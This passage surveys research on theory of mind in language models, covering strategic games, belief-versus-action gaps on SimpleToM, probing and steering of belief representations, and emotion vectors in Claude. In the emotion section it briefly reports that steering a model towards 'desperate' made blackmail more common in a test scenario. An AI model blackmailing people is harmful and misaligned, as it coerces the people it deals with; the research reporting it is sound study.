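### Newer models in repeated games

Those models are all old, most of them from 2023. Newer ones do much better at the same game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, a 2026 comparison of people and language models, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 win repeated rock, paper, scissors more often than people do, because they find and exploit patterns in an opponent's play much earlier. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, does worse than people, and its play gets worse as the record of past rounds grows. The researchers also used a computer search to find programs that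 behave like each player. The programs that imitated the best language models kept a more detailed model of the opponent than those that imitated people, though a program can reproduce a player's moves without working in the same way.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, for this gap between belief and action. The researchers asked what the model believed about its opponent and calculated the best reply to that belief. The gap has nearly closed in games with two possible moves, where the best reply would have earned more than the model's own play in only 8.5 per cent of trials. With three possible moves, the figure was 28.1 per cent.

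A model can also play far better than its stated beliefs would suggest. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Against a partner that repeats one move, it lost only 0.074 points a round, slightly less than the table-based learner. Yet it predicted the partner's move correctly only 63.7 per cent of the time, and it would have lost 0.544 points a round if it had acted on those predictions. This result is odd if the model chooses its moves by consulting its beliefs about its partner.

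The model did less well against some partners that responded to its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more by both cooperating than by both defecting. A "tit-for-tat" partner cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move, so a good player has to consider how its choice will affect the partner's next one. The model predicted 88.9 per cent of this partner's moves but lost 4.789 points a round (the payoffs are larger in this game), about five times what it would have lost by acting on its predictions.

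### The mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in stories. One of theirs reads, in paraphrase: a tube of crisps has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions in separate prompts:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
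3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The correct answers are that Mary is not aware of the problem, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. The stories never state explicitly that the main character is unaware, so the model must infer, for example, that Mary cannot see into a closed tube. Language models drafted 3,600 stories about situations such as hidden defects in second-hand goods, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid.

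The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
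| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Llama-3.1-405B almost always answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but nine times out of ten it then answered that she was unreasonable to pay. The second answer was probably based on what the reader knows rather than what Mary knows.

Gu and colleagues call the first question *explicit* theory of mind and the other two *applied*. The applied questions do not test functional theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' sense, because the model only predicts Mary's behaviour and comments on it, which is still literal theory of mind. It never interacts with her. *DialToM* (2026) stretches the term in a similar way by treating forecasting how a conversation will develop as a test of functional theory of mind. SimpleToM's gap is therefore between two kinds of statement about the same person, which makes it more surprising in one way, since the model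 does not have to decide how to act itself.

The near-perfect scores on the first question may overstate the models' ability, though. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model could get full marks by always answering "no", as in the faux pas test. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 per cent on this question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1 per cent, and the smaller model probably doesn't understand people better. The large models are less likely to have scored well by defaulting to "no", but the scores alone can't rule that out.

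The third question may also be harder because it is ambiguous. "Was that reasonable?" normally means reasonable given what she knew, but someone could read it as asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so this ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Writing the belief down first

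If a model has the right belief about Mary but does not use it, a reminder should help. Gu and colleagues repeated the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt before asking the second or third. The reminder adds no information about Mary that the model had not already produced, although it does hint that her knowledge matters.

| Model | Behaviour: no help | Reminder | Step-by-step reasoning | Judgement: no help | Reminder | Step-by-step reasoning |
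|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 62.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 57.2 | 10.0 | 25.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 84.1 | 39.4 |

With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered nearly all the behaviour questions and most of the judgement questions correctly. This is good evidence that it could use the belief but usually had not done so. The other two models improved greatly on behaviour questions, but their accuracy on judgement questions stayed below 50 per cent, so failing to use the belief explains at most part of their errors. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference to any of the three models.

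On questions about behaviour, telling the models to think step by step helped less than the reminder did, and one of GPT-4o's answers shows why. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. In numbered steps, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and concluded that he would call animal control. The steps never addressed whether he could know about the snake. Writing out its reasoning lets a model take the person's beliefs into account but doesn't ensure that it will.

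Models trained to reason seem to act more often on the beliefs they attribute to others. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which uses a false-belief test that models answer by choosing an action, notes that these models often copy parts of the scenario into their reasoning and so prompt themselves towards the right answer. Without written reasoning, a model has to do all of this internally. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a small reasoning model playing the prisoner's dilemma. In one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the researchers measured, after each sentence of reasoning, the probability the model assigned to that type of opponent and its probability of defecting. The probability of defecting rose sharply once the model had settled on the right type. This pattern would be expected if the model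 were consulting its belief about the opponent, although the paper illustrates it with a single round.

Models show the same gap between judgement and action when no other mind is involved. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool, and whether they then use one. One large Qwen3 model judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly, by 42.6 percentage points. For the version trained to reason, the difference was 2.0 points. At least some of the failure to act on beliefs about other people may therefore reflect a general difficulty in acting on judgements.

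### What small models can recover

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests the two explanations against each other. The "capacity limitation" hypothesis is that a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction. The "latent competence" hypothesis is that it has the relevant knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The researchers gave three fairly small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B, various kinds of help and measured how much each kind improved performance.

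On SimpleToM, Llama recognised the character's mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Its average over all three questions, 51.5 per cent, does not show this gap. The table shows its score on the behaviour question with each kind of help.

| Help | Behaviour questions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief retraining | 37.1% |
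| Reminder of the mental state | 63.2% |
| An answered example in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and brief retraining | 69.7% |

The brief retraining is the researchers' own method. Before each question, it adjusts a small set of added weights in three steps, using an answered question from a similar story. The change is undone afterwards. The retraining helped a little, but most of the gain came from the reminder, which leaves the network unchanged.

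Saxena and colleagues take this as cautious support for latent competence in some tasks. Recovery shows that the ordinary score understates what a model can do with help, but an answered example may add information that the model did not have. It may also just show which answer is usual, a real possibility on a benchmark where the character is always unaware. The answered example that raised Llama's behaviour score to 66 per cent also lowered its judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0.

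The strongest evidence for a capacity limitation comes from DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over a series of scenes. The researchers gave the models a table of the characters' correct mental states, so the models did not have to infer them. Accuracy rose only from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent for Qwen, from 19.7 to 22.0 for Llama and from 13.0 to 14.5 for GPT-oss. Each question had seven or eight options, so even with the table GPT-oss did barely better than guessing. Like Llama-3 when it was given its partner's next move, these models could make little use of the relevant facts they were given.

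The size of the gap varies widely between tests. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories with several characters, it was between −0.8 and 8.5 points, compared with 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM. It also depends on how researchers ask the questions or score the answers. Gu and colleagues had tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same SimpleToM stories and reported 88.1 per cent on awareness, 38.5 on behaviour and 54.6 on judgement, whereas Saxena and colleagues found 99.4, 28.9 and 26.2. Both teams found a large gap, but their judgement scores differ by 28 points, which is a reason not to rely on any exact figure. Saxena and colleagues did not test frontier models and leave open whether their findings apply to those models.

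### Picking the same word without talking

A story test cannot show whether a model would adapt to a partner, so Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game in which the model has to. Two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. They succeed if they find a *Schelling point*, an option that each expects the other to choose. In one game, player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other:

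| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon cannot allow for a tailor, so the tailor has to allow for the surgeon |
| Neither knows | Bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

The prompt specifies what each player knows and what each knows about the other's knowledge. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Two players choosing at random would match a quarter of the time and would both choose the expected word about 6 per cent of the time.

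Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most of the other models, which were smaller, matched in only about 20 to 30 per cent of the games in which one player knew more than the other. Usually the tailor made the mistake, choosing "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew the tailor's profession. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

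Here the evidence favours the view that weaker models lack a usable picture of their partner. The prompt supplied the facts, and some versions told the models to think about them, yet the models' written reasoning often got them wrong, for instance by treating private knowledge as shared. Rocca and colleagues also found many games in which the reasoning correctly tracked who knew what but the players still failed to match, so the same type of model could fail either to track what each player knew or to act on it.

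The last condition may be difficult partly because of its answer key. A tailor who knows nothing about the other player might notice that "stitches" goes with both "scalpel" and "fabric", and expect a sensible partner to notice it too. If both players reasoned this way, they would match, which is the game's stated aim, but the researchers would count the match as accidental. They have not yet tested people, so nobody knows whether most pairs would pick "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the written reasoning, which may have given it an advantage.

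### Changing what other people think

Two other tests from 2026 measure whether a model can influence mental states. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) introduces SocialMindChange, in which one of four characters tries to support another over five connected scenes. For example, the supporter may have to encourage someone who is losing heart without putting off a competitive colleague. Five graduate students answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Nine models averaged 22.4 per cent, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 48.9 per cent.

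The test is meant to measure action, but the model only picks from multiple-choice options. The answers come from a plot that a language model drafted and people checked. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2 per cent, worse than guessing among twenty options, so some of the failures may be due more to the format of the replies than to a lack of understanding.

GPT-4o chose the best next thing to say in 62 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of mental state involved, but correctly answered only 33 to 41 per cent of questions about how such remarks would change people's states and why. People did about equally well on both. GPT-4o could often pick a suitable remark without being able to say how it would affect the listeners, much as the small DeepSeek-R1 was better at playing than at predicting. GPT-4o may have learned what supportive people tend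 to say, which would be enough to choose well in familiar situations.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could get characters in a simulated setting to hold specified beliefs by acting, without talking to them. They also turned each task into ordinary questions about the same beliefs, to compare acting with answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, and succeeded on roughly 80 per cent of the action tasks. It was the only one of six models to outperform a group of 40 people, though its results varied more than theirs between settings. This ability could be used for or against the interests of the person being influenced, and the test does not distinguish the two.

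On SimpleToM, GPT-5 scored 98.5 per cent on questions about what a character knew but 64.4 per cent on questions about what she would do. This is compatible with its result on Slater and colleagues' task if GPT-5 can use beliefs but does not always do so unprompted. Their task states the goal in terms of beliefs, so a model can hardly overlook them, while SimpleToM's story about the crisps never mentions any. This would also explain why a reminder helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet so much. It explains the weaker models' results less well, because they made mistakes even when the prompt supplied the relevant beliefs.

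The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in other ways. In Slater and colleagues' simulation, characters form beliefs by fixed rules from what they witness, so a model could track those beliefs by recording who witnessed what. Predicting what a shopper will do takes more general knowledge of people. A closer test would use one set of situations, vary only whether the prompt draws attention to beliefs, and require an action each time. Even then, a wrong action would not show whether the model had represented the belief and ignored it or had never represented it.

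## Evidence from inside the networks

When a model labels Mary unreasonable for buying mouldy crisps, researchers with access to its internal activity can look there for a sign that it encoded her ignorance of the mould. The two main methods are probes and causal interventions.

### Reading a network and changing it

As Keller and Eisenmann explain, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises it in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The numbers for "bat", for example, might at first reflect both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. These numbers are the network's *activations*, which it computes anew for every text. Its *parameters*, the connection strengths it learned in training, stay the same.

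A *probe* is a small program that predicts some property of the text from the activations. To look for false beliefs, researchers run the network on many stories, record the activations and label each story with what the character believes. They train the probe on some stories and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add the results and turn the total into a probability. If such a simple program does well on new stories, the activations must contain the information in an easily readable form.

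Even if a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network may not use it. A probe could probably tell from the activations whether a story has British or American spelling, but the spelling has no bearing on where Sally will look for her chocolate. Similarly, the belief reports that ToMnet learned to predict did not affect the agents' moves. A probe may also have learned to detect something other than belief. If every character with a false belief has left the room, a probe for false beliefs may only be detecting that the character is absent.

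A *causal intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them while it runs. If changing the numbers that seem to encode Sally's belief makes the model answer "box" instead of "basket", its answer depended on those numbers. Researchers can push the activations in a chosen direction (*steering*) or replace them with activations from another story (*patching*). They also need a control, such as a random push of the same size, because enough damage to any part of a network will change its answers.

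### What Noor believes about the milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied both methods to two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Its stories came from BigToM, a 2023 benchmark. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about the milk and trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

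| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

This design rules out some shortcuts. A probe that detected only whether the statement was true, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would predict her belief correctly half the time. A linear probe cannot combine the two facts itself, because it only adds up weighted numbers. If it predicts her belief accurately, the network must already have combined them.

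Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of Mistral's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at detecting what the character believed, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80 per cent accurate. Yet Mistral itself answered only 33 per cent of the benchmark's false-belief questions correctly. The network evidently contained information about characters' beliefs that its answers often did not reflect, as the "latent competence" hypothesis would predict.

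The probes show only that the network keeps what has happened in the story separate from what Noor thinks has happened. They do not show that it represents itself as someone with a view, so the word "self" in the paper's title is generous. Zhu and colleagues use it because they treat the true state of the pitcher as the model's own belief, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the result as a distinction between self and other.

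The researchers intervened by steering the most informative heads while the model wrote its answer. The table gives the percentage of belief questions each model answered correctly. The last column counts only stories where the model got both versions right, which requires it to distinguish a character who saw the change from one who did not.

| Model and direction of steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
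|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, "it is false" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, "the character believes it and it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

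For Mistral, this is good evidence that the representation affects the answers, since random steering did almost nothing and steering along the combined direction nearly doubled the score in the last column. DeepSeek's result is weaker than its large gain on false beliefs suggests, because it did worse on true beliefs and hardly improved at getting both right. Steering seems mostly to have made it favour the out-of-date answer, whether or not the character had seen the change.

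Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found for belief questions to questions about what the character will do. Mistral then answered both versions correctly for 33 per cent of stories, up from 26, and DeepSeek for 37 per cent, up from 31. When the models had to infer a belief from an action, Mistral improved from 16 to 22 per cent, while DeepSeek fell from 29 to 28. The tasks may therefore share part of a belief representation, but applying the direction had little effect outside the original task.

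### Bob, Carla and the lookback mechanism

Steering shows that something in the network matters without showing how the network arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. They wrote a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". According to Prakash and colleagues, the network works as follows:

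1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, first object and first drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second of each. These marks record order only. The marks for the characters and objects appear in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for "second drink" (layers 33 to 38). It does the same at "beer" for Bob and the bottle.
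3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks move to the final colon. Attention finds the matching marks at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. The network then uses "second drink" to find the word that carries this mark, and brings back the word itself, "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

Steps 3 and 4 are both *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the network stores a marker with a piece of information and later uses a matching marker to retrieve it. This is useful when the network processes the story before the question, because the facts needed for the answer are not yet known.

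The most convincing test uses a second story in which Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on both stories, then copied the activations at the final colon from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying a layer after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activations at the colon already encoded the word by that stage.

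Patching layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The lookback account predicts this because at that stage the colon holds only "first drink", which refers to tea in the second story but beer in the original one. If the network had merely linked Carla's name to a likely drink, there would be no reason to expect "beer".

In other versions, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should believe that the cup contains coffee. In these versions, the researchers found evidence of a third lookback, which connects the sentence about seeing to the question. Patching from a story where the character could see into one where he could not changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. The patch worked at the sentence about seeing in layers 10 to 23, and at the question after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both places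 at once, which is expected if two copies of a mark have to match. With only two characters in the stories, they could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

Prakash and colleagues chose models that were good at the task. Llama-3-70B was right 95 per cent of the time without the sentences about seeing and 92 per cent with them, compared with 72 and 31 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used only stories that the model answered correctly, so their account explains the model's successes but does little to explain mistakes such as the one about Mary.

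How much of this is theory of mind is debatable. The prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. This gives the model the step from seeing to knowing that GPT-4 missed with Anna's transparent container. Also, nobody in the story about Bob and Carla has a *false* belief; Bob just doesn't know what is in the cup. The first two lookbacks would presumably work just as well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?"

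The third lookback is closer to tracking a belief, because it makes the answer depend on what a character could see. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which does include false beliefs. The mechanism may be general-purpose bookkeeping, but it could still count as belief tracking, since people presumably also use their ordinary memory to keep track of who saw what.

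### Damaging a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed the models' parameters instead. They estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's performance on stories like Kosinski's, and excluded those most important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters, never more than 0.005 per cent of all parameters, with an average value.

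On Kosinski's tasks, the average score of Llama-3-8B fell from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9 to 43.4. Changing the same number of parameters at random had almost no effect. Even so, the detailed results do not support the idea that theory of mind resides in a tiny part of the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the popcorn stories.

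| Story | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sam only reads the label | 87.5 | 96.0 |
| The label is correct | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Someone tells Sam what is inside | 89.5 | 66.5 |
| Sam looks inside | 41.0 | 17.0 |

The damaged model did better on the false belief and worse wherever Sam knew the truth. Most of the 15 models did worse on false beliefs as well, but four improved on this kind of false-belief story.

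The damage also made most models worse at repeating a text word for word and at MMLU, a broad exam. Wu and colleagues trace these effects to the system that most of the models use to keep track of word positions. Jamba, which lacks that system, improved slightly, from 61.8 to 63.4 per cent. A model that loses track of where words are will struggle with any question about an earlier detail, and lookbacks would probably suffer too. So the parameters seem necessary for these theory-of-mind tests because they support a general ability to process text.

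The size of the drop is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 levels of damage for each model and reported the most harmful. Random changes are also a weak control. A more informative one would test the damaged models on equally long stories that don't involve beliefs, such as the one about an out-of-date photograph that three-year-olds find difficult.

Most of this work uses models that anyone can download, because researchers need access to the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that belief representations are better and more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions. Prakash and colleagues extended their analysis to Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) uses interventions to study higher-order theory of mind, also in two downloadable models. Whether the leading commercial models track beliefs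 through lookbacks is still unknown.

### Whose emotion the network represents

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, including "desperate" and "calm". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them an *emotion vector*, a direction in the model's activations that can be used both to detect the emotion concept and to steer the model.

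The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and left the rest of the message unchanged, the "terrified" vector became more active.

To separate the user's feelings from those the model expresses, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user has put all his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation. Activity at the colon just before the reply correlated only weakly with activity at the end of the user's message (0.11) but strongly with activity during the reply (0.87). The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases.

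Sofroniew and colleagues then varied the emotions of the human and the assistant independently in a set of dialogues. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other party. While Claude is replying, the network can therefore represent the user's emotion separately from the emotion expressed in its reply.

But these directions distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than Claude from the user. They swap roles when the speaker changes, and they also appear in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no special representation of Claude's own feelings.

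They also looked for a signal that tracks a speaker's emotion all the time, even when the emotion is hidden. A probe picked the hidden emotion from 15 options 76 per cent of the time on new dialogues of the same kind. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They add that a lasting emotional state could still exist in a form that a linear probe would miss.

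Steering showed that the emotion vectors affect what Claude does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77 per cent of comparisons with an activity that had been rated equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone, steering an earlier version of Claude towards "desperate" made blackmail more common.

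These effects concern the assistant's own behaviour. To show that Claude uses its representation of the *user's* emotion, researchers would have to change only that representation and check whether Claude responds to the user differently. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that the vectors do not imply that the model feels anything, so an active "sad" vector is not by itself evidence that the model shares a user's sadness.

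### Does theory of mind require an inner model?

Riemer and colleagues' definition of functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the other agent, so even the table-based learner that did so well at rock, paper, scissors meets it to some degree. Anyone who prefers Premack and Woodruff's definition will want to find something inside the system that represents what the other agent believes or wants.

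Probing a network cannot settle which definition to adopt. There is a good practical case for the functional one, since people who work with an AI system mostly care whether it adapts to them. Requiring an explicit model might also exclude systems that solve the problem in a way nobody has thought of. But a rock-paper-scissors player can adapt to an opponent who always picks rock without learning anything useful for a conversation with him. A system that has worked out what somebody believes can use that conclusion for many purposes, including ones its training did not cover.

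Evidence from inside a network can help show whether it uses a single representation of a person's belief to answer different kinds of questions. If Mistral has such a representation of Noor's belief, changing it should alter the model's answers about what she thinks, which drink she will say she is serving, and whether the taste will surprise her, but not its answer about what is really in the pitcher. The representation should also work the same way whether Noor saw the swap or heard about it from a colleague. If the model instead relies on a separate shortcut for each kind of question, an intervention should change only one kind of answer. Zhu and colleagues' transfer experiment is a partial version of this test. Its gains of six or seven points on questions about actions fit either a weakly shared representation or a mixture of a shared representation and separate shortcuts.

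The lookback mechanism shows why people could still disagree about whether a model represents beliefs, even after a complete analysis of the network. The model's answer about what Bob believes depends on whether certain marks match. That may satisfy people who require only a record of who knows what, and answers that depend on it, but those who think a belief must be connected to desires and actions will want to see those connections in the network too.

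Even an explicit representation that the network uses may be wrong about the person. Zhu and colleagues could check their probes because the story determines what Noor believes. Suppose instead that a probe on your office program detects "annoyed" when your colleague writes "fine, do it your way", and that removing this representation changes the program's draft reply. This would show that the program represented her as annoyed and used that representation to draft the reply, but she may only have been in a hurry.

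The emotion vectors carry the same risk. The man who took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol said he felt great, but the "terrified" vector was active, which Sofroniew and colleagues interpret as the model's assessment of his situation. A developer who used that vector to monitor users' feelings would record him as terrified. The vectors also come from stories Claude wrote, so they reflect what the model associates with a word such as "desperate", which may differ from what desperate people say they feel.

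## Inferred feelings compared with people's own reports

A network's activations cannot show whether "terrified" described the man who had taken too much Tylenol better than "great" did. Psychologists usually treat the person's own report as the standard for judging what he or she felt. They call how closely an observer's inference matches that report *empathic accuracy*, and they had several ways of measuring it in people long before language models existed.

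### How researchers score a guess about a feeling

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the original method around 1990. A camera records two people talking. Each of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down. An observer watches the recording, which pauses where one of the two stopped it, and writes down what that person was probably thinking or feeling. Judges compare each guess with the person's own account and give no points if they differ, one if they are similar and two if they mean essentially the same. Ickes has put the average at about 20 per cent of the possible points for strangers, and up to about 35 per cent for close friends and married couples.

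Judging pairs of sentences is slow, so later researchers simplified the comparison. *I Know How You Feel* builds on Ickes's approach and has targets and observers choose from the same list of words. The list has six basic emotions, such as anger, and 25 finer ones, such as irritation, nervousness and disappointment.

Another common version uses continuous ratings. The target tells a camera about an emotional event, then watches the recording and moves a dial to show how positive or negative they felt at each moment while speaking. The videos in *Not As Good as You Think?* include a woman talking about a ballet scholarship she won as a child and someone describing a dispute with a landlord. Observers watch the same videos and use the dial to rate how they think the target felt. *Victims of Bullying* averaged the ratings over five-second intervals and correlated each observer's ratings with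 the target's. On this measure, people do fairly well on average but differ a lot. The young adults in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents* had a mean correlation of 0.62 with the targets, with scores ranging from 0.21 to 0.92.

An observer's ratings can correlate highly with the speaker's own if they rise and fall at the same points in the story, even if they are too high or too low overall. In the invented example below, a tenant describes a dispute with her landlord, and her feelings are rated on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive), with 5 as neutral.

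| | Ratings over five intervals | Correlation with the tenant | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant herself | 4, 3, 2, 3, 5 | – | – |
| Observer A | 8, 7, 6, 7, 9 | 1.00 | 4.0 points |
| Observer B | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.48 | 0.8 points |

Observer A gets a perfect correlation despite believing that the tenant was happy throughout. Scoring by correlation allows for differences in how people use scales, since one person's 3 may be another's 4. But the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain* measures accuracy by how far the observer's score for each emotion is from the target's, and on that kind of measure observer B would do much better than observer A.

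### Imagining and asking

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) found no consistent benefit from putting yourself in another person's place, a common piece of advice for understanding people. Their long series of experiments included naming emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy. Overall, the people who imagined the other's perspective did slightly worse. Before these experiments, the researchers described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people, and 68 per cent predicted that observers who followed the advice would be more accurate.

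The last of the 25 experiments tested 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. The experiment added a group who instead spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

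| Strategy | Correlation with the partner's ratings | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any they liked | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asking about all of them | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about 3 of the 20 exactly right, so these people had learned something about their partners in ten years together, but not a great deal. Asking unsurprisingly worked, since it comes close to being told the answers. It helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, because the researchers had chosen statements that had little to do with one another. The experiment was also about opinions, not feelings. The more useful finding, in the last column, is that people who had imagined their partner's day thought they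 had done nearly as well as people who had asked about every statement, but got fewer than half as many right.

Eyal and colleagues explain that imagining someone's perspective gives you no new information about them. A similar instruction, to take a character's perspective, did help GPT-4o with stories about nested beliefs, perhaps because such a story contains everything the answer depends on and the model only has to keep track of it. When you imagine a coworker's perspective, careful thought can't fill the gaps in what you know about them.

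### Models that read people's stories

Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models with 127 students, some of whom read the same transcripts while others watched the videos and so could also use the speakers' faces and voices. The models judged the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as the students did, and this held for positive and negative emotions separately.

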